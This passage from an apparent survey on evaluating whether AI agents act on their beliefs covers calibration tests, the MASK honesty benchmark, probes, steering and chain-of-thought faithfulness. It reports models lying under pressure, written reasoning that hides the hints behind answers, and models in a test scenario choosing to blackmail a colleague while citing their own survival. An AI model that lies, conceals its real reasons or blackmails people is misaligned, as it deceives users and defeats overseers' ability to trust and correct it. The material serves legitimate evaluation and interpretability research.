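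Noise in the reports could explain part of the failure. In a rough calculation that assumes the underlying beliefs are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 can account for an error reduction of up to about 6%, close to the averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Noise cannot easily explain DeepSeek's result on heart disease, where adding the action reduced the error by 22% (with an interval from 10% to 33%). DeepSeek's reports there had a standard deviation of 0.08, enough to account for a reduction of about 4%. Llama's 15% reduction on the same task could be mostly noise, because its reports varied twice as much as DeepSeek's.

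The researchers checked whether poor calibration caused the failures by replacing each reported probability with how often the event actually occurred when that probability was reported. All 16 combinations still failed. This correction cannot remove noise, because it gives two identical reports the same new value even if the beliefs behind them differed. In the study of costs, Yamin and colleagues averaged five reports per case, and the estimated costs changed by less than 2%, but costs depend more on the general level of the reports than on the error in each one. A direct check would be to average many reports, repeat the sufficiency test and see whether the extra information in the action disappears.

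### What passing the tests cannot show

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random meets the sufficiency condition, since neither its reports nor its actions are related to the truth. A sophisticated agent could also report false numbers and act as if it believed them. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests would not rule out such deception, and describe a pass as failing to refute the report.

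Much simpler distortions also pass the tests. Suppose an agent always reports half its real belief, so a belief of 0.8 becomes a report of 0.4. The report still contains all the information in the belief, and higher reports still go with more refunds. If the agent's real threshold is 0.7, its behaviour looks exactly like that of a sincere agent with a threshold of 0.35. The identification problem recurs because, without known costs, the tests can check only the order of the reports, not their level.

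The monotonicity test also can't check whether choices change in the right direction. An agent that refunds less often as its reported probability of a duplicate charge rises still passes, because the test allows any preferences that fit the choices, including a preference for refusing valid claims. An evaluator normally knows which action is right when the charge is a duplicate, and can therefore require the share of refunds to rise with the reported probability. Comparing the reports with the true frequency of duplicates would reveal an agent that reports half the probability it believes, unless its beliefs happen to be double the true frequency.

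### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder infer a model's latent belief from many answers rather than a single report. They tested nine models on three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result. They used 500 cases for each kind of question and 16 prompts for each case.

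| Type of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | Give a number, choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose a range |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to screen the patient |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Stated costs | 4 | Missing the disease costs 4 times as much as needless screening |

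The arithmetic from the refund case gives the same threshold for all the examples in the last three rows. Smolin and Wilder used the values 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

In their statistical model, z is the latent belief about a case. For each decision prompt j, the probability of choosing the action depends on z by

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

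where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z / (1 − z), and α and β are numbers fitted to that prompt. A higher belief always makes the action more likely. A large β produces a sharp switch from one action to the other, and a small β a gradual one. The reported probability varies around z itself, which fixes the scale.

The researchers fit these numbers on one set of cases and test them on others. For a new patient, they might estimate z from the three probability reports alone and predict the 13 decisions. They also estimate z from the decisions and predict the reports. If the model's answers were largely unrelated, these predictions would fail.

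For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases with different answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two latent numbers, or allowing more complicated curves, did not noticeably improve the results, so one number per case seems to be enough.

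For the best models, the method also made accurate predictions on prompts and domains it had not been fitted to. In one test, the researchers fitted it on thresholds and costs and then predicted how models would respond to bets. In another, they fitted it on two domains and predicted decisions in the third. These results suggest that the latent number is more than a summary of habits on one kind of question.

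An evaluator testing a strong model may not need all 16 prompts. For the best models, a single numerical report achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other answers combined. For example, if the full set ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the single report would rank at least 86% correctly. For weak models, one report was a much poorer substitute.

When Smolin and Wilder replaced the single report in the sufficiency test with the latent belief estimated from all the answers, the decisions of highly capable models contained little further information about the truth, with violations below 5% on their relative scale. This is what we would expect if noise in single reports had caused some of the earlier failures. But the models and tasks were different, and the latent estimate included the decision under test, which may have made the sufficiency condition easier to meet.

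Because the reported probability fixes the scale of z, if a model halved all its reports, the estimate of its latent belief would also be halved. The instructed thresholds provide a check. A model that halved its reports but otherwise followed instructions would appear to act at 10% when told to act at 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra's apparent thresholds were close to the instructed ones, so either its reports are on the right scale and it follows the instructed rule, or two errors cancel.

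All of this evidence comes from single questions with the relevant information already in the prompt. The models did not search for anything, and they made each decision immediately after reasoning about it. An agent that forms a belief early in a long run and acts twenty steps later has more opportunity to act in a way that doesn't reflect that belief.

### The belief of a model and the belief of one run

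Two runs of the same model can reach different beliefs from the same evidence. Smolin and Wilder measured this by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. Each model then continued each of its pieces five times, giving a probability each time. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning it was continuing.

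A model's belief is therefore something like an average over its possible runs, and a particular run can depart from it. Answers about the same case usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent, so a model's runs share part of their beliefs.

An evaluator has to decide whether to measure the refund agent's general judgment or its judgment in a particular run. To learn how the agent generally judges charges like C2, the evaluator can ask it in many fresh conversations. But a fresh conversation may give the wrong explanation for why the agent refunded C2 on a particular occasion, because its reasoning could go differently. For that, the evaluator can copy the trajectory up to just before the refund call and ask for the probability in the copy. The original run continues without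 the question, so asking cannot change the action, and repeating the question in several copies shows how much the report varies.

The tests of sufficiency and monotonicity elicit the report and the decision in separate, fresh conversations, so they show how well a model's reports describe its decisions in general. A model could do poorly on them because its beliefs differ between runs, even if it acts on its belief in every run.

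### Separating a lie from an error

A statement to a customer is also a choice, and it can depend on the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. If the refund agent tells the customer that C2 is a separate purchase, it may have misread the record, or it may have recognized C2 as a duplicate and lied to save the shop money. *The MASK Benchmark* separates these cases by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its statements when it has no evident reason to lie.

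The benchmark defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intention that the listener accept it as true. An error is a false belief. Applied to a duplicate charge, the definitions give four combinations:

| Belief about C2 | Statement to the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Duplicate | Honest and accurate |
| Separate purchase | Separate purchase | Honest error |
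| Duplicate | Separate purchase | Lie |
| Separate purchase | Duplicate | Lie that happens to be true |

An evaluator who compared the statement only with the facts would miss the lie in the last row and confuse the two middle rows.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples has a pressure prompt, such as a request to write a press statement for which the truth is inconvenient. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page for the benchmark's public ranking, describes how the evaluator uses neutral questions to find the model's belief. The evaluator asks the model a direct question three times, for example whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers agree, the evaluator asks two related questions once each. The model counts as having a belief only if all the answers are consistent. Another language model then identifies the answer in each response, and ordinary software compares the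 answer under pressure with the belief.

In early 2025, the ten models in the benchmark's main table lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest, which supports measuring the two separately. The lying rates are now out of date, since the best models on the later ranking have honesty scores of about 96%.

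The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief. Scale Labs reports that such cases make up about 25% to 35% of responses, so a model may openly tell the truth less often than its score suggests. Scale Labs also points out that a model's score rises when its beliefs are unclear. For example, an agent that contradicts itself whenever it is asked about C2 could not be counted as lying about it.

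The procedure assumes that the pressure prompt can change what the model says but not what it believes. The benchmark therefore excludes prompts that claim to offer new evidence. For this assumption to hold with a tool-using agent, the evaluator has to ask the neutral question after the agent has read the same records as under the pressure prompt. If the evaluator asks it in a fresh conversation, the agent has not seen C2's order number, and the missing evidence alone could explain a difference between its two answers.

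The answer to a neutral question is also only another report. If a model knowingly gave the same false answer to every neutral question, the benchmark would classify a deliberate falsehood as an honest error. The benchmark's designers tried to create situations in which a false statement would be intended to mislead, but the benchmark does not check for that intention in each response. A model that treats a request for a false press statement as a writing exercise may therefore be counted as lying.

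### Whether prediction is enough for belief

Interpretationism is a philosophical view that defines belief in terms of successful prediction. In the version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If one number predicts 16 kinds of answer, an interpretationist has good grounds for calling that number a belief.

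Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models, and look for a representation inside the model that plays the role of belief. Researchers search for such representations with probes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
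| Coherence | It respects logic and does not depend on wording | It treats "the cup is right of the dog" and "the dog is left of the cup" alike |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | The same method reads beliefs about cities and about numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it from true to false makes the model's answers worse |

No single criterion is enough. A representation of what most Westerners believe would be accurate on simple facts and fairly coherent, but it would differ from the truth on disputed questions. Accuracy is also hard to test where it would be most useful, because researchers need questions with settled answers to test it.

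Yamin and colleagues regard their behavioural tests as a way of measuring one of these criteria, use. They also measured a form of coherence by asking models for the probability of a disease with and without a further fact about the patient. The probability without the fact should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of the fact, weighted by how likely each value is. All the models were substantially inconsistent, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A refund agent could act consistently on its reports even if those reports broke the rules of probability.

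A sceptic can accept all the predictions and still deny that the model believes anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. Keeling and Street clarify the dispute by distinguishing two meanings of "degree of belief". Behaviourists mean a quantity that an observer derives from choices, while mentalists mean a real state that helps to cause them. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean a real state, and that the evidence for one was inconclusive when they wrote in 2024. A model trained to imitate human language could produce plausible statements of confidence without having any such state.

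Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual measurements would find the state if it existed. A single report is one random draw from the answers the model might have given. Repeating the question helps by showing how often the model gives each answer, but these frequencies depend on the temperature, which the evaluator chooses. If a model answers "duplicate" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so about 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% at 2, although the model itself has not changed. They suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained, usually 1, but argue that researchers would still need to explain why the frequencies should reflect the model's confidence.

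The dispute matters most to a developer who wants to correct the agent's action by correcting its belief, because a number can predict an action without causing it. Yamin and colleagues tested this kind of correction by putting the true probability of disease into the prompt. They had predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its belief changed but how it weighed the outcomes did not. The predicted and actual improvements were slightly negatively correlated (−0.26).

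The models were less inclined to defer once the prompt contained a probability, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. When the researchers allowed for this change, the correlation rose to 0.75, but they had estimated the new penalties from the same decisions they were using them to explain. Telling a refund agent that C2 has a 0.9 probability of being a duplicate could likewise change both what it believes and how readily it acts.

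## Inferring belief from internal activations and written reasoning

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also look for evidence of its beliefs in its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) and in the reasoning it writes before it acts. Either may contain the right conclusion about charge C2 even if that conclusion did not affect the refund.

### How a linear probe works

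Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, has 2,880 activations per token in each layer. A linear probe is a formula that turns such a list into an estimate of a single fact. For the refund agent it might be

Pr(C2 is a duplicate) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations and w is an equally long list of weights. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

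To find the weights, the evaluator runs the agent on a few thousand simulated charges and saves the activations at the last token before the agent acts. The evaluator labels each saved list 1 if the charge was a duplicate and 0 if it was not. A fitting program then adjusts w and b, without changing the model, until the formula's output matches the labels as closely as possible. Finally, the evaluator tests the result on new charges.

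The labels give the truth about each charge because nobody has a record of what the agent believed. The probe therefore gives the most accurate estimate its formula can extract from the activations, and that estimate may be more accurate than the one the agent acts on.

Researchers often keep probes simple so that the probe doesn't make inferences the model never made. For example, the activations may hold two order numbers that the model never compared. A flexible probe could learn to compare them itself, and the evaluator would then wrongly attribute the comparison to the model.

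Simple probes can miss information that a model's activations contain, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is missing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to decode a model's final answer while the model was still reasoning. Probes that read a single token did little better than guessing, but probes that combined many tokens succeeded. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a map of a maze from GPT-OSS-20B as it looked for a route to a goal. In 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe identified 39% of the squares correctly and a small neural network identified 76%.

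### Available information and used information

Even if a probe reads "duplicate" from the refund agent's activations with 99% accuracy, the agent could still be refunding C2 because the customer insisted. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gave an early demonstration of this problem by training networks on language tasks that either did or did not require a grammatical property, such as verb tense. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

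In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong result into an earlier step. Given one corrupted and one clean problem, a linear probe scored the corrupted one higher over 98% of the time, but its score barely predicted which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer.

The researchers call this "knowing but not saying", which somewhat overstates the finding. They trained the probe to separate corrupted problems from clean ones, so nothing in its training would lead it to rank the corrupted problems among themselves. A model might also detect that something is wrong, try to use that information, and still fail to correct the arithmetic.

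*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three findings that are easy to confuse. Applied to the refund agent, they are:

- **Weak decodability:** the probe works on new charges of the kind it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe still works when the evaluator changes the input, for example by swapping the order number. This helps to rule out shortcuts, such as a probe that reads the customer's tone.
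- **Steerability:** changing the decoded signal changes what the agent does.

Only steerability bears directly on whether the information can affect the action.

### Pushing the activations

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in which the activations can move. Moving them along it raises the probe's estimate that C2 is a duplicate. Steering adds such a push while the model is running:

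h′ = h + αd

Here d is the direction, scaled to length one, and α is the strength of the push. If the agent refunds C2 more often after a push towards "duplicate", the direction can influence the action. Any large disturbance might change the output, so *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares each push with pushes of the same size in random directions. It also tests removing the activations' component along d while leaving the rest unchanged.

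A weak effect has several possible explanations:

- The model does not use the information.
- The model uses it, but in a form spread over many layers or tokens, most of which the push leaves untouched. Arghal and colleagues could change their agent's choice of move only by replacing activations in all layers at once.
- The behaviour has no room to move. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe decoded the truth perfectly from a model that never answered truthfully in one kind of context, and steering left the rate of true answers at zero. Since the rate started at zero, the test could have detected an increase but not a decrease.
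- Effects in opposite directions cancel. To check for this, the same study also ran a version in which the correct answer determined the direction of each push.

A strong steering effect is also ambiguous, because steering may act through a route that the model does not normally use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports steering directions that produce a behaviour although the model's own output layer cannot decode the relevant information from its activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats decoding and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

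### Decoded beliefs in strategic games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used both methods on three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models played three kinds of game in which important information was hidden. In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each chose action A or B, and a table gave the payoffs. The other two were a simplified form of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to keep the others from noticing.

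The researchers compared what a linear probe decoded with what the model said when asked. The decoded belief was more accurate for the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own), an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. The model's report was more accurate only for the secret word, for which the researchers could not fit an ordinary probe. They instead compared the activations with the model's internal representation of each candidate word.

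The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled games and so could correct for regular errors in the model's estimates. The model had to report its estimates without such training. The probe was not simply solving the games from the information in the prompt, since a linear formula given only that information stayed near chance on the equilibrium. The formula did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves.

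The decoded beliefs also had systematic weaknesses. In round 15 of the matrix games, a probe learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations much faster than the moves in between. This pattern resembles people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list best, but it shows only how easily each move can be decoded, not how much it influences the decision.

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether beliefs changed as Bayes' rule requires. For example, if one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time, each A should double the odds in favour of the first type. The researchers correlated the actual changes in log odds with the required changes. For decoded beliefs, the correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in the other two. Llama's updates in the matrix games were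 about the right size early on and too small later.

Steering had limited effects. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent and checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true. In the matrix games, the choices moved closer in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-OSS-20B stayed near chance in poker. The effects in The Chameleon were also at chance, but the steering direction there came from the same makeshift method that had decoded the secret word poorly.

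### What the unused information was worth

Sobotka and colleagues calculated which action had the highest expected payoff given the model's decoded belief in each of 1,000 matrix games. Choosing that action would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of the games. Llama's play closed 34% of the gap between random choice and perfect play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

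The 95% figure measures how often there was a gain, not how large it was. A model that picks the better action with 99% probability still does slightly worse than a rule that always picks it. However, the researchers report that their conclusion holds when they replace the model's probabilities with its most likely action.

The result is also limited to two-action games against an opponent whose strategy never changes, with prompts that required the models to reply with only a single letter. Part of the loss came from a bias toward the letter A. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B much less when B was better. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias without reliably raising payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model whose activations were not available, the gap between beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in two-action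 games but returned in games with three actions.

A sceptic can object that the probe may capture only one component of a richer representation that governs the model's actions. A weak steering effect would then show that the probe is a poor approximation, not that the model fails to act on its beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that the gap could arise in this way, so this explanation does not count against its existence. The accurate estimate is present when the model chooses, in a form that the next part of the network can read directly, but the model does not make full use of it. They add that the payoff comparison does not depend on what the probe direction does inside the model, because it involves no steering, and that models also played worse than their own reported beliefs would have allowed.

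The reply shows that the models waste information, but not that they believe one thing and do another. Sobotka and colleagues define a belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can read from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein count use among the marks of a belief, so by their standards an estimate with no influence on the output would be a weak candidate. The difference affects how to repair an agent, because a refund agent that reaches a conclusion but does not act on it needs a better link from conclusion to action, while one whose activations only contain the information needed for a conclusion may still have to draw it.

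### Splitting regret in two

Okcu and colleagues measure the gap with a formula that separates acting against a belief from being uncertain. Let q(s) be the decoded probability that the world is in state s, and let v(s, a) be the value to the agent of taking action a in that state. The expected regret of an action is how much worse it does, on average, than the best action for each state:

Δ = E[max v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

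E is the average over states weighted by q, and each maximum is over the available actions a′. This regret is the sum of two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = max E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

I = E[max v(s, a′)] − max E[v(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the best action given the belief. I is the value of perfect information, the gain from learning the true state before choosing.

The refund case has two states. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to C2 being a duplicate, and that a wrong refund has a loss of 1 and a wrong refusal a loss of 3.

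| | Duplicate (0.6) | Separate purchase (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund C2 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Refuse | −3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Best action for each state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent refuses, its expected regret is 1.8. The belief-action gap makes up 1.4 of this, since a refund would have been worth −0.4 instead of −1.8. The other 0.4 is the value of knowing what C2 really is. If the agent issues the refund, the gap is zero but the regret is still 0.4, so an evaluator who looked only at total regret would fault an agent that had done the best it could.

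### Reasoning in the grid world

Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-OSS-20B in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step and chose one of four moves. The researchers decoded its location with a small neural network, and used linear probes to decode the state of the door and whether the agent had the key. They inferred the values from the agent's choices by looking for values under which it tends to move to higher-valued states.

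The measurement was made twice for each of 3,194 decisions, once with a move the model was forced to give before reasoning and once with the move it made afterwards. The table also gives results for the 762 decisions in states absent from the probes' training data.

| Quantity | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
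| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the belief-action gap shrank and the decoded belief became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more certain.

The gap could also shrink because the decoded belief became less certain, even if the agent does exactly the same thing. In the refund example, an agent that refuses has a gap of 2.6 if its decoded belief in a duplicate is 0.9, but only 1.4 if the belief is 0.6. The probes did become less precise after reasoning. In new states, they found the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, and came within one square of it 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% afterwards.

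The researchers repeated the comparison on the 2,465 decisions for which all probes were right both times, and the gap still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. But the probes were less certain after reasoning on these decisions too. Nearly all of these decisions must also come from states used to train the probes, since the probes so rarely located the agent in new states.

The inferred values are another weak point. They predicted 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a gap between belief and action. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two columns are not measured in quite the same way. The experiment tested one model on one layout, and the answer to every question about the state was directly visible, unlike in tasks where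 an agent has to piece together a customer's history from several tools.

In an earlier maze study, Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 82.5% of the same model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze, 58% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent often acted sensibly on a mistaken belief about the maze. Yet about 87% of all moves were optimal in the real maze, more than on the decoded map. The model evidently acted on better information than the probe recovered, so a mismatch between an action and a decoded belief may be due to probe error.

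### When the choice settles

Written reasoning can be read without a probe, but an agent's preference can settle before the choice appears in the text. To see when the choice forms, Okcu and colleagues cut the agent's reasoning off at many points and made it choose a move at once. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move no longer changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

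In the decisions where the researchers also asked the agent about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of its six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these changes, so the choice did not simply follow from a correction of the agent's beliefs.

The point of commitment varies between models. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning in the same way on mathematics, logic and science problems. Gemma 4 26B's answer was often settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B's after 43% to 68%. They describe later steps as having little or no effect on the answer.

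Their own test suggests that reasoning written after the point of commitment has some effect on the answer. They altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers after that point, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs, and when they altered half of them, it kept its answer in 72%. Altering the numbers before that point reduced these rates to 61% and 27%, but in those runs they had also removed the later text, which might otherwise have helped the model recover.

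The difficulty of the question also matters. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a second language model that tried to infer the answer from the written reasoning. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On hard science questions, the two improved at about the same pace. The researchers call the first pattern performative reasoning. That label may not fit a model that has a strong first guess and is checking it, but an evaluator who reads "let me see whether C2 is a duplicate" still cannot assume that the model has not yet settled on an answer.

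### Whether the text names what drove the answer

To test whether written reasoning is honest, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and honest reasoning would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran the test on 12 open models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart, so the results depend partly on the method of judging.

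The reply that a user sees reveals less than the reasoning does. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both reasoning and reply in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate in the other study, left the hint out of its reply in at least 92% of its cases. The search is crude because it counts words such as "source" and "pattern", which may appear in long reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. Some models would also have chosen the wrong answer without a hint.

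Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when the prompt contains no artificial hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not fully faithful.

A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer without mentioning what influenced the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the opening part of this reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive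 sentence. The hint had biased many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. In the refund case, a customer's insistence could similarly bias each step of the agent's reasoning about order numbers.

Conversely, a model can state a reason that has little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes decide to blackmail a colleague, and the models' reasoning includes remarks about their own survival. They removed these remarks and had the models continue, repeating the removal whenever a similar remark reappeared. This hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect.

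### Editing the reasoning

Changing a reasoning step is a direct test of whether it affects the answer. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in the reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o and let the agent continue. Its answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of cases on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the written reasoning mostly does not determine the answer.

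That conclusion goes too far. In one case, the reversed step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave its original answer. Khanzadeh observes that agents often notice the contradiction in a later step and correct it. An agent that makes this correction is using its reasoning, and it is right to reject a false premise. The sample is also unclear, because the paper describes 500 questions but an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning, and the three percentages cannot all come from a total of 30.

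Okcu and colleagues got a very different result from the grid world. They added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the agent's second choice was the correct move. The agent switched to that move every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. An important difference is that Okcu and colleagues made the agent choose immediately after the edit, while Khanzadeh let it go on reasoning and recover. A test that forces an immediate choice may overstate the influence of a sentence in a normal run, and it partly measures how readily the model accepts a suggestion.

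Another drawback of inserted text is that the model might never have written it. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero, but sentences with similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Small effects from text the model didn't write, as in *Project Ariadne*, are therefore weak evidence that the model's reasoning doesn't influence what it does.

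In the grid world, editing activations was much less effective than editing text. Okcu and colleagues chose a place in the network from which they could decode how decided the agent was, and pushed the activations there towards a particular move. The agent made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens with those from another decision redirected the agent in 20.8% of cases. The researchers accept that these results do not prove the agent did not use the information. The place from which they could decode how decided the agent was also may not be the place that determines which move it chooses.

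### From reasoning to conclusion to action

An agent can reason faithfully to a decision and then act against it, or act on a decision that did not follow from its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined these two steps separately in a poker simulator. Some agents had to state their decision on a labelled line before acting. Their actions contradicted that decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

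When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from the free text, the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked the wrong phrase from sentences that weigh several options, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". Evaluators who find that an agent contradicts its own reasoning should therefore first check for extraction errors. The low mismatch rates are also easy to explain, because the agent wrote its decision just before the action, in the same response. They provide little evidence about whether an agent acts on a conclusion it reached many tool calls earlier.

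The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. Wang had agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, and a rule for choosing between folding, calling and raising. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the required share at 0.167. The rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the share by more than 0.05, but Haiku called because its hand was "marginal". Misapplying the rule in this way accounted for 33% of Haiku's classifiable errors, compared with 8% of DeepSeek's. Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications were too cautious, which suggests that the cause was not simply an inability to compare two numbers.

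Wang describes this as agents breaking their own rule, but the prompt had dictated the rule word for word. The rule is also crude for poker, and a player may have good reasons to call with a middling hand. Haiku may have been acting on a judgement that it could not express in the required lines. With a prompt to apply the rule mechanically, its misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so at least some of them depended on how strictly it interpreted the instruction.

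An evaluator could similarly require the refund agent to write "duplicate" or "separate purchase" before any refund call, which would make its conclusion easy to compare with the record and the action. But as Wang acknowledges, making an agent write out its steps may change how it decides. An agent that must write a verdict on C2 might check the order number more carefully than it otherwise would.

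## Why an agent acts against what it says it believes

Suppose the refund agent reads both billing records, reports a 0.9 probability that C2 is a duplicate, and then tells the customer that no refund is due. The agent may have failed to act on its belief, but there are other possible explanations, and each requires a different fix.

| Explanation | In the refund case | Test | Result that supports it |
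|---|---|---|---|
| The report was not the belief behind the action | The agent says 0.9 to please the customer but acts on 0.3 | Collect many reports and compare them with the true answers | The actions reveal something about the truth that the reports leave out |
| Costs or instructions made the action reasonable | The prompt treats wrong refunds as very serious | State the costs and vary them | The action changes near the threshold that the costs imply |
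| The menu forced the action | The agent wants a human to decide but has no tool for asking one | Add the missing option | The agent takes it |
| A habit or a label chose the action | The agent picks whichever option comes first | Shuffle the labels, or change what a familiar action does | The choice follows the label or the familiar action |
| The question and the action drew on different contexts | The evaluator asked in a fresh conversation | Ask in a copy of the run, just before the action | The mismatch disappears |

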